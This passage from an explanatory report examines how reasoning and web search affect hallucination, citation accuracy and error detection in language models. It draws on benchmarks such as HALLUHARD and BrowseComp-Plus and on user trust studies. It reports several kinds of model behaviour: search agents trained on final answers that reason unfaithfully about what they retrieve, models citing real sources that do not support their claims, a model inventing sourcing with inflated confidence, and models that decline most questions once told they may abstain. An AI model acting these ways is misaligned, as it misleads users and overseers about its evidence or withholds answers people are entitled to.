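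The pairing was essential. In one experiment, all the examples with answers were single-fact questions and all the examples without answers were multi-step questions. The model then abstained on 96% of multi-step questions even when the documents contained the answers, and answered 83% of single-fact questions when the documents did not. It had learned to tell the two kinds of question apart instead of checking the document. Raising the share of examples with answers led to more unsupported answers, and lowering it led to needless abstention. The researchers trained only non-reasoning models and Qwen3 models with reasoning off, so it is unclear whether the method would prevent the increase that reasoning caused.

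### Faithfulness or obedience

One objection to these tests is that they partly measure whether models follow instructions. Vectara and Zhang et al. both tell models to use only the text, so a model that adds a true fact loses marks even though it misleads nobody. If the annotators' proportions held for Vectara's whole original test, about 4% of R1's summaries and 2.5% of V3's would contain a hallucination that was not benign. This estimate is rough because the sample is unrepresentative, but the gap is far smaller than the one between the models' overall hallucination rates of 14.3% and 3.9%.

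The same objection applies to the results on missing answers. Zhang and colleagues found that every model sometimes gave the correct answer when the document lacked it, and that larger models usually did so more often. A model that does this must have either remembered the answer from training or guessed it. In *HalluWorld*, where memory could not supply the answers, reasoning had little effect on how well GPT-5.5 recognised unanswerable questions about the logs. Part of the harm in PFaithBench may therefore come from models recalling facts while they reason. But the two tests used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

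Relying on memory also causes errors when a document contradicts what the model remembers. Zhang and colleagues included documents with a deliberately altered fact. With reasoning on, Qwen3.6-27B gave the document's answer to 54% of questions about the altered facts, compared with 90% for the original versions. Without reasoning, it did so for 47% of the questions about altered facts, and reasoning improved this mainly by making the model abstain less. A similar problem could arise with a genuine document that is newer than the model's training data, such as a revised price list.

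Whether the objection matters depends on the task. Where true additions are welcome, as in a news digest, there is little evidence that R1 was much worse than V3. In a summary of a medical record, even true additions would be errors. The case for reasoning is strongest when the source certainly contains the answer and the model has to combine details or follow a sequence of events. If the answer may be missing, the Qwen results suggest that reasoning often makes an unsupported answer more likely, although Qwen3.5-9B was an exception.

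## What changes when a reasoning model can search for sources

A model with a search tool can look for another document when the first one lacks the answer, and it can check a guess it made from memory. Search makes short factual answers much more accurate. In long answers with citations, it stops models from inventing most of their sources, but models still often cite real sources for claims those sources do not support.

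### How a search agent works

A search agent is a model that can search repeatedly while it reasons. It writes some reasoning and then a query. Software runs the query and adds the retrieved text to the model's context. The model then reasons further and either searches again or answers. Each query can build on earlier results, so an agent can answer questions that require more than one search.

One such question, from the benchmark BrowseComp-Plus, asks for the title of an animated film from the 1980s. The clues are that a 2023 article discusses the film's allegorical theme and that the article's author shares a name with a winner of the AIA Henry Adams Medal. An agent might look up the medal's winners, search for film articles by people with those names, and open the most likely results.

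The agent can fail at any step. It might search only for famous films of the decade and never find the article, or rely on an inaccurate list of medal winners. It might open the right article but pick a film that the author mentions only in passing, or name the right film but add an interpretation that isn't in the article.

Even a good query can return poor sources. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects questions for which web search gives conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. Non-reasoning models such as GPT-4.1 answer almost none of the questions in its main set correctly. The researchers chose these questions because they were hard, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary searches fail.

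Search works very well for short questions with a well-documented answer. Fan and colleagues cite 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search, which leaves little room for improvement because about 3% of the benchmark's questions are faulty. Without search, GPT-5 got 41% right at low reasoning effort when Zhao and colleagues told it to answer only if sure.

### More reasoning with and without search

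Zhao and colleagues also gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, with and without a search tool, and increased its reasoning in both conditions. The table shows the results with search. The last two rows follow from the first two.

| GPT-5 mini with search | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 41.2% | 53.0% |
| Wrong answers | 16.6% | 8.0% |
| No answer | 42.2% | 39.0% |
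| Error rate among attempted questions | 29% | 13% |

Without search, the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens at the highest setting as at the lowest. Its accuracy did not change, and its hallucination ratio rose by more than 10 points.

When longer reasoning reduced hallucinations in the closed-book tests, it did so mainly by making models abstain. With search, GPT-5 mini abstained slightly less often but gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Search can supply facts that the weights lack, so more reasoning can then help with questions the model previously lacked the information to answer.

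This is the clearest controlled evidence that the value of longer reasoning depends on access to sources, because the model and the questions were the same in both conditions. The differences are probably too large to be chance, but they come from one model and one benchmark. With more effort, the model may also have run more searches, so the gain could come from finding better documents, reading them more carefully, or both. The experiment also does not show what longer reasoning does when no source contains the answer. When the supplied documents lacked the answer, most of the Qwen models that Zhang and colleagues tested gave more unsupported answers with reasoning on.

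### A test of long answers with citations

Short answers are easy to check, but people often ask for explanations, so Fan and colleagues built a test called HALLUHARD. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. One legal question asks whether a court would admit a witness's testimony about a defendant's travel plans. After each of the tested model's first two answers, another language model reads the conversation and asks a follow-up question, making three turns in all. Except on coding questions, the tested model must cite a source for each factual claim.

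The grading software takes up to five claims from each answer. For each claim, it first looks for the cited source and checks whether the citation's details are correct. It then reads the source, including PDFs, to see whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, an answer cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but claimed that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires questions whose answers should not change over time.

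Coding answers rarely cite sources, so the grader checks for packages, imports and functions that do not exist. If it finds even one, it counts the whole response as a hallucination.

Under these strict rules, a source that supports only part of a claim does not count as support, and a legal citation with the wrong year fails. A true statement also fails if the model cites the wrong source for it. The failure rates are therefore much higher than the share of false statements.

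On about 120 research claims, the grader agreed with two human annotators' joint verdicts on 97% of the citations and 88% of the judgements about support. The annotators themselves agreed on support 92.5% of the time, so this check is harder for people too. To limit costs, the researchers ran 100 of the 250 opening questions in each of the three subjects with citations, and all 200 in coding.

### How much web search helped

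Fan and colleagues tested two models with and without web search. The table gives their hallucination rates.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search → search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search → search |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
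| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. The rate rose for GPT-5.2 in law and for Claude in coding. Both increases are small enough to be chance, but a benefit as large as the one in research or medicine would have been obvious.

The researchers tested Gemini without search because the grader could not open the links it returned, and open-weight models without search because their developers' services did not offer it. Both models in the table date from late 2025. Newer models may do better, since GPT-5.2 without reasoning or search averaged 58.8%, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5.

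### Real sources that do not support the claim

Fan and colleagues report the two checks separately for the research questions. Subtracting the citation failure rate from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims whose citation is correct but whose source does not support them.

| Research questions | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search → search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search → search |
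|---|---|---|
| Citation is wrong or invented | 28.1% → 6.4% | 38.6% → 7.0% |
| Claim lacks support | 73.8% → 51.6% | 83.9% → 29.5% |
| Citation is correct but claim lacks support | 47.2% → 46.2% | 45.4% → 22.6% |

Search made wrong citations rare for both models. For GPT-5.2, however, the share of claims that were correctly cited but unsupported hardly changed. Search may have replaced some invented sources with real ones but left the claims unsupported. For Claude, this share fell by half but was still more than one claim in five.

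An unsupported claim that cites a real source is harder for a reader to catch than an invented source. The link works and the title fits the subject, so the reader has to open the source and find the relevant passage.

One cause may be that the models could not read everything they cited. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the search results. Claude cited encyclopedias more often than GPT-5.2, which cited research papers more often. Fan and colleagues think this difference explains much of the gap between the two models. Claude's lower rate is therefore weak evidence that it reads sources more carefully, because it may just have relied on sources that are easier to open and summarize.

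A model can also give the right answer and cite the wrong passage. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers but point to the wrong sources* describes CiteVQA, a test with 1,897 questions about supplied PDFs. Models must mark the exact paragraph, table or figure that supports each statement. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 for its answers alone, but 59 when both the answer and the citation had to be right. Some failures in HALLUHARD may also be true claims with the wrong source.

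### Reasoning without search

HALLUHARD also tests the common claim that reasoning models hallucinate more on open-ended recall. Without search, the models must produce both facts and citations from knowledge stored in their weights. The table compares hallucination rates with reasoning off and on.

| Model, off → on | Law | Research | Medical guidelines | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
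| GPT-5 | 52.8% → 46.9% | 91.1% → 87.3% | 92.8% → 83.8% | 50.3% → 41.2% | 71.8% → 64.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4% → 33.5% | 79.4% → 75.3% | 72.7% → 74.0% | 36.8% → 32.2% | 58.8% → 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.4% → 55.7% | 90.1% → 88.6% | 89.0% → 88.1% | 67.8% → 74.6% | 75.8% → 76.8% |

The results for the two OpenAI models contradict the claim, since reasoning lowered their rates in seven of eight comparisons. Reasoning made little difference to DeepSeek-V3.2 except in coding, where the model did worse with it. Reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's average rate by 5 points, and adding search lowered it by another 15.6.

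Python was an exception to the OpenAI models' improvement in coding. With reasoning on, the hallucination rate for Python rose from 28.7% to 34.7% for GPT-5, from 22.7% to 30.0% for GPT-5.2, and from 48.7% to 59.7% for DeepSeek. Each comparison covers only about 150 responses per setting, but all three changed in the same direction. Most models also invented the least in Python, so there was less for reasoning to correct.

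Fan and colleagues compared effort levels on the legal questions and found that raising the reasoning effort further had mixed results. The last column shows the approximate number of hallucinated claims, which is each hallucination rate multiplied by the number of claims.

| Model and effort | Hallucination rate | Claims | Hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, none | 46.4% | 1,267 | 588 |
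| GPT-5.2, low | 28.8% | 1,449 | 417 |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 33.5% | 1,472 | 493 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 25.7% | 1,477 | 380 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, low | 46.2% | 1,184 | 547 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, medium | 44.7% | 1,389 | 621 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 44.8% | 1,454 | 651 |

Most of GPT-5.2's improvement came from turning reasoning on at all. Fan and colleagues suggest that more effort does not consistently help because it produces longer, more detailed answers with more chances for error. Claude's results fit this explanation. It cited 734 different sources at low effort and 1,073 at high effort, but its hallucination rate stayed about the same, so the longer answers would contain more unsupported claims. The true increase in unsupported claims could be larger than the table shows, because the grader took at most five claims from each answer.

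The explanation does not fit GPT-5.2 as well. At high effort it made the most claims and had its lowest hallucination rate.

Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about artworks and papers. The models abstained more often when the work was invented than when it was real but obscure. The researchers suggest that an obscure work leaves some trace in the training data, which makes a guess more likely. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 abstained more often, especially on obscure items, while the DeepSeek model tended to abstain less. A search could often settle questions about obscure works, but a model that decides for itself whether to search may still answer from memory if the name is familiar.

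### Mistakes that carry over into later turns

Hallucination rates rose as conversations about law, research and medicine went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, because each new answer depends on the whole conversation so far. In the research conversations without search, between about 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later.

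| Model | Incorrect references in first answers | Repeated later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning off | 299 | 16 (5%) |
| GPT-5, reasoning on | 223 | 21 (9%) |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 166 | 34 (20%) |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 152 | 19 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 (4%) |

Reasoning did not reliably stop the OpenAI models from repeating a bad reference. But most incorrect references did not reappear, so direct repetition probably explains only part of the rise. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, because the model that wrote them had instructions to make them specific.

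In coding conversations, the hallucination rate fell over the three turns. These conversations tend to begin with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which gives the model fewer opportunities to invent things.

### Search agents trained only on final answers

Developers can train a model to search by rewarding it when its final answer is right. This reward does not depend on how the model uses the documents it finds. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) examined several small agents trained this way, including Search-R1, ReSearch and DeSA.

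They checked whether each query followed from the reasoning before it, whether the reasoning after a search properly used the retrieved text, and whether the final answer followed from the last piece of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the use of retrieved text. The table shows results on HotpotQA. A score of 1 would mean that all the reasoning after searches was faithful to the retrieved text.

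| Agent | Right answers | Faithfulness to retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| ReSearch-7B (base version) | 40.6% | 0.586 |
| Search-R1-7B | 43.3% | 0.564 |
| Search-R1-7B, also rewarded for correct format | 43.6% | 0.236 |
| DeSA-7B | 42.4% | 0.160 |

The agents were about equally accurate, but their faithfulness varied widely. Even for the most faithful agent, the judge found fault with about 40% of the reasoning that followed a search. A right answer is therefore poor evidence that an agent used its sources properly. The agent may have remembered the answer instead, since a model that answered directly without searching still got 18% of the HotpotQA questions right.

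The judge marked reasoning as unfaithful whether it misread the text or ignored it, so an agent could score low without misreading anything. The version of Search-R1 with a format reward often issued its next query without discussing the results of the last one.

On HotpotQA, the judge accepted 82% of Search-R1's queries as matching the agent's reasoning, but only 26% of DeSA-7B's. These results do not fully support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that all the agents wrote queries that matched their reasoning.

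To improve the use of sources, they added two small rewards to Search-R1's training:

reward = *A* + 0.05*U* + 0.02*S*

Here *A* is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. *U* measures how faithfully the reasoning uses the retrieved text, and *S* measures whether the final answer appears in the last piece of reasoning. If *U* and *S* are at most 1, a wrong answer with perfectly faithful reasoning gets a reward of at most 0.07, while a right answer with unfaithful reasoning gets at least 1. Larger weights on faithfulness made the agent less accurate.

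Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge every step during training would have been too slow and expensive, so the researchers trained a smaller model to reproduce its judgements. It agreed with one researcher's labels on 91 of 100 examples.

They also found that the timing of the reward mattered. The table gives averages over seven question sets for versions that added only the reward for using retrieved text.

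| Training | Right answers | Faithfulness to retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, final answer only | 43.1% | 0.608 |
| Faithfulness reward phased in after the first pass through the training data | 44.7% | 0.697 |
| Faithfulness reward from the start | 43.3% | 0.766 |

Applying the reward from the start produced the most faithful reasoning but almost no gain in accuracy. Zhou and colleagues think the reward discouraged the agent from trying different ways of searching and reasoning early in training.

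The same small judge model provided the training reward and the faithfulness scores in this table, so some of the faithfulness gain may come from training the model to score well with that judge. The accuracy gain does not have this problem, and three more training runs with the phased-in reward gave similar accuracy (44.2% to 44.6%). But the accuracy gain is less than two points, and better use of sources may not fully explain it. On 2Wiki, a set of multi-step questions, accuracy rose from 38.1% to 42.3% although faithfulness barely changed (0.349 to 0.354).

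Like MARGO, the new method scores an abstention no higher than a wrong final answer, so it gives the agent little incentive to stop and report that its searches found nothing.

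## How to choose and set up reasoning models for factual work

The best settings for a reasoning model depend on where the answer can come from. The model may be able to work it out from the prompt, recall it from training, or find it in a supplied document, or it may have to search for it. A team that handles several kinds of question may need different settings for each.

| Where the answer lies | Reasoning | Effort to start with | Failure to test for |
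|---|---|---|---|
| Derivable from the prompt | On | Medium | Answers to questions that lack a necessary detail |
| Stored in the model | On for most models | Low | Wrong answers where the model should abstain |
| In a supplied document | On if the document certainly contains the answer, otherwise compare on and off | Low or medium | Answers the document does not support |
| Available only by search | On, with a search tool | Medium or high | Real sources that do not support the claim |

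Reasoning helps most clearly when the answer follows from the prompt, as in a dosage calculation. The main failure is answering when necessary information is missing. To test for it, a team can take questions it has already solved, delete one necessary detail from each, and count how often the model still gives a definite answer.

GPT-5's results on SimpleQA support starting at low effort for questions the model answers from memory. It got twice as many right at low effort as at its minimal setting, while higher effort mostly added wrong answers. Some developers seem to advise otherwise. OpenAI recommends the "none" setting for tasks where speed is critical, and lists "fast information retrieval" among its uses. An earlier version of Google's guide *Gemini thinking* suggested that thinking could be off for straightforward fact retrieval. Turning reasoning off is reasonable when the model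 only has to copy a phone number from the prompt, but the GPT-5 result suggests that it could lead to fewer correct answers when the model has to rely on memory.

Many users can no longer turn reasoning off. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject requests for no reasoning, although GPT-6 Luna accepts them. Some Claude models let users set only an effort level, which Anthropic's *Effort* describes as a trade-off between thoroughness and token use.

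Higher reasoning effort is easier to justify when the model can search, as GPT-5 mini's results with and without a search tool showed. Search is also safer for obscure facts that the model may not have stored.

### What a wrong answer costs

Suppose a right answer gets no penalty, an abstention gets 1 penalty point because someone has to look up the answer, and a wrong answer gets *c* points. Model A, from the earlier example, gives 15 wrong answers and 45 abstentions per 100 questions, so its total penalty is 15*c* + 45. Model B gives 35 wrong answers and 15 abstentions, so its total is 35*c* + 15. B has the lower penalty only when *c* is below 1.5.

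If looking up an answer takes five minutes and an unnoticed error takes an hour to fix, *c* is 12. Model A then creates about 19 hours of work per 100 questions and Model B about 36, although B gets more questions right. A value of *c* below 1.5 is plausible only if users notice most errors immediately. For a single question, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 1 − 1/*c*, which is 75% when *c* is 4.

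The same calculation shows when reasoning is worth using in the SimpleQA experiment by Zhao and colleagues. For the two GPT-5 models, "off" means minimal reasoning.

| Model | Cost per 100 questions, off | Cost per 100 questions, on | Reasoning is cheaper when |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.5*c* + 55.4 | 14.9*c* + 43.7 | always |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.4*c* + 2.6 | 40.6*c* + 37.3 | *c* is above 0.8 |
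| Qwen3-8B | 77.1*c* + 19.1 | 30.0*c* + 66.7 | *c* is above 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.1*c* + 58.3 | 48.1*c* + 29.5 | *c* is below 1.5 |

Reasoning was worth turning on for the first three models, since a wrong answer normally does more harm than an abstention. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was worthwhile only where errors did little harm.

Which current model to choose also depends on how harmful errors are. On the difficult specialist questions that Artificial Analysis uses, Claude Fable 5.1 gives more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but also about 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions. By this calculation, Claude Fable 5.1 is the better choice only when *c* is below about 1.5.

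When a model answers from documents, the calculation also depends on how often the answer is missing. Qwen3-8B's results on PFaithBench imply that, when *c* is 1.5, reasoning is worth using if fewer than about 40% of the documents lack the answer. When *c* is above about 2.3, reasoning is not worth using even if every document contains the answer, because it replaced abstentions with wrong answers as well as right ones.

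These formulas leave out the price of running the model. OpenAI does not show developers the reasoning tokens but charges for them as output tokens. GPT-5 mini averaged about 300 reasoning tokens per SimpleQA question at low effort and 3,300 at high effort. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, reasoning for 1,000 questions would cost $3 at low effort and $33 at high effort. Both sums are small compared with what errors can cost in staff time, so the stronger argument against high effort here is that it produced more wrong answers. Delay may matter more in a live conversation. OpenAI says low effort adds a modest delay, and recommends its second-highest setting only when tests show a clear benefit that justifies the wait and expense.

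### Measuring the trade-off on a team's own questions

A team learns more from a test on the questions it actually receives than from published results. The test needs a few hundred of these questions with known answers, plus some that have no answer, such as questions about invented products or details missing from a document. The team should then run all the questions with the same prompt at each effort level.

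Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy, hallucinations and abstentions together. These invented results for 200 questions show why:

| Effort | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Cost when *c* is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 96 | 24 | 80 | 176 |
| Medium | 100 | 36 | 64 | 208 |
| High | 102 | 50 | 48 | 248 |

Someone choosing by accuracy alone would pick high effort, which is the most expensive option here. With 200 questions, the rise from 24 to 36 wrong answers could be chance, but the rise from 24 to 50 almost certainly isn't. Running each effort level more than once shows how much the results vary from run to run.

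A language model can do the grading if someone checks a sample by hand. The team should also count responses that ran out of tokens, because they can look like abstentions, as some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's did. OpenAI warns that a model can use up its token limit before producing any visible answer, and suggests initially reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output.

Not every effort level needs testing. For a move to GPT-5.6, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* suggests trying the current level and the one below it, and using the higher levels only when they measurably improve quality.

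### Which safeguards work

The easiest safeguard is to tell the model that it may abstain. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* claims that explicit permission to say "I don't know" can drastically reduce false information. Zhao and colleagues' results support this for some models, such as Qwen3-8B, but the same instruction made GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 decline most questions. A team should test the wording on each model and include questions the model can answer, to detect needless refusals.

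The evidence for requiring citations is weaker. Models without search often gave wrong or invented citations in HALLUHARD, so it is risky to ask for sources from a model that can't look anything up. Fan and colleagues required citations both with and without search, so their test doesn't show whether requiring them reduces errors. Anthropic also recommends asking for direct quotes. Ordinary software can check whether a quote appears in a document, but someone still has to judge whether it supports the claim.

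Checking each claim separately can deal with that problem. Vectara's language-model grader matched human verdicts far more often when it checked one sentence at a time, and the HALLUHARD grader, which reads the cited sources, usually did too. But with standard software, such checks can take minutes per answer, which would be acceptable for a report but not for a chat.

Asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer needs no outside source, but it uses more compute. This reduced wrong answers in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but for o3-mini the reduction was only about 5 percentage points and took more than 15 times as many reasoning tokens. The method also fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, because the agreement makes that answer look correct.

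Stated confidence is the least reliable of these safeguards. In the tests by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, it was often close to chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Reasoning can also inflate it. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a model asked for Walter Matthau's first film. Step-by-step prompting raised its stated confidence from 0.2 to 1.0, but its answer, which it attributed to "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", was wrong. Repeated sampling gave a better warning because the answers disagreed. The right one, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of 15 samples in one test and 1 of 20 in another, so a vote would not have chosen it.

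### Whether reasoning helps automatic detectors

A hallucination detector scores how likely each answer is to be wrong. Some detectors use the model's token probabilities, some use its internal state, some use a comparison of repeated samples, and others use the model's own assessment of its answer. Cheng and colleagues tested eight detectors on four open models, with and without three kinds of chain-of-thought prompt. They used three sets of factual questions and one of news summaries, and graded the answers in two ways, for a total of 768 comparisons.

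Detection got worse with a chain of thought in 440 of the comparisons, or 57%. About half would have got worse by chance if the prompts had made no difference, so this is a modest tendency. The two detectors that compare samples did somewhat better, getting worse in 48 and 56 of their 96 comparisons. A detector based on token probabilities got worse in 64, and one that asks a model to compare the samples got worse in 68.

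Cheng and colleagues conclude that methods based on self-assessment, including stated confidence, suffered most. Their counts only partly support this. The other seven detectors account for 398 of the 440 declines, so stated confidence declined in 42 of 96 cases. Its declines may have been larger, however, as in the Matthau example.

Chain-of-thought prompting may weaken error detection partly because it removes the errors that are easiest to detect. Cheng and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B on the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Chain-of-thought prompting cut the model's error rate from 19% to 8%, but the score for detecting errors from token probabilities fell from 0.80 to 0.76 (0.5 is chance). A user of that system would probably still see fewer errors, but a detector that worked well without reasoning needs retesting once reasoning is on.

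Detectors can also read the chain of thought, but some seem to rely on the final answer rather than the reasoning. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) replaced the final answer in each response with the correct one and left the reasoning unchanged. In a second test, they deleted the steps that stated the answer. A detector that judges the reasoning should be about as accurate after these changes, but the accuracy of several detectors changed substantially.

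Zollicoffer and colleagues then built a simple scorer that doesn't use the final answer. It checks for signs such as increasing hedging, irregular step lengths and little shared vocabulary between ten samples. The scorer matched or beat more complex methods on unaltered responses and was more robust to the two changes. But the tests covered mathematics, science, object tracking and causal reasoning, so it's unclear whether the same signs reveal a false date recalled from memory.

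Other results suggest that reasoning traces contain useful signs of error. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that admissions of uncertainty are more common in incorrect traces. That makes doubt in the trace worth flagging, especially since models often leave it out of the final answer. The same study found that 3.7% of traces with a factual error led to a right answer, compared with 75.6% of traces without one. Differences in question difficulty probably explain part of this gap, as in the comparison by Gekhman and colleagues.

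Much of a long trace may be noise to a detector. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B made an arithmetic error in an 84-step trace. Removing 70% of the steps raised the detector's score for the answer from 0.41 to 0.86. In a second example, similar filtering lowered the score of a correct answer from 0.77 to 0.28. Both examples are selected mathematics problems, so they do not show how often the method works.

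Teams that use closed models can apply few of these methods, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show summaries instead of the full reasoning. They can still compare samples of the final answer, as with any model.

### How visible reasoning affects readers

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that hallucinations from reasoning models look more credible and are harder for users to notice. User studies only partly support this.

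In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high school graduates DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions.

| What participants saw with the problem | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
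|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an explanation in its favour | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the table, the full trace made people accept more right answers but did not change how many wrong ones they accepted, so it did not help them catch errors. This does not support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against the answer, but each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so a difference of 7 points could be chance.

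Some evidence suggests that reasoning traces can persuade users. When participants called a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 44% of the answers they accepted were wrong. But people may call a trace helpful because they already agree with the answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that trust depended mainly on whether users agreed with the model's answer, even when its reasoning was flawed. Omitted steps were the hardest errors to notice.

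The format of the reasoning also affects how well people can check it. For *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 people to assess GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, and planted a single error in some of the traces. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in a plain chain of thought. With the preferred formats, they more often reported errors in correct reasoning, and they showed high trust and little willingness to check.

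These studies mostly tested problems whose steps a reader can follow, or errors that contradict the question. When Lim and colleagues used factual questions, they planted errors in only two of the six formats. A reader has less to check when a trace states a fact from the model's memory. For example, nobody could tell from gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about John Mylopoulos that the list of award winners it described was invented. Links to sources are more useful in such cases, if the reader opens them.

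Experience alone may not teach users when to be careful. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people started with high trust in language models and did not significantly adjust it to a model's ability unless they learned the correct answers. They even followed helpful human advisers less often than models that gave mixed advice. A team could provide this feedback by showing users questions from its own tests that the model got wrong.
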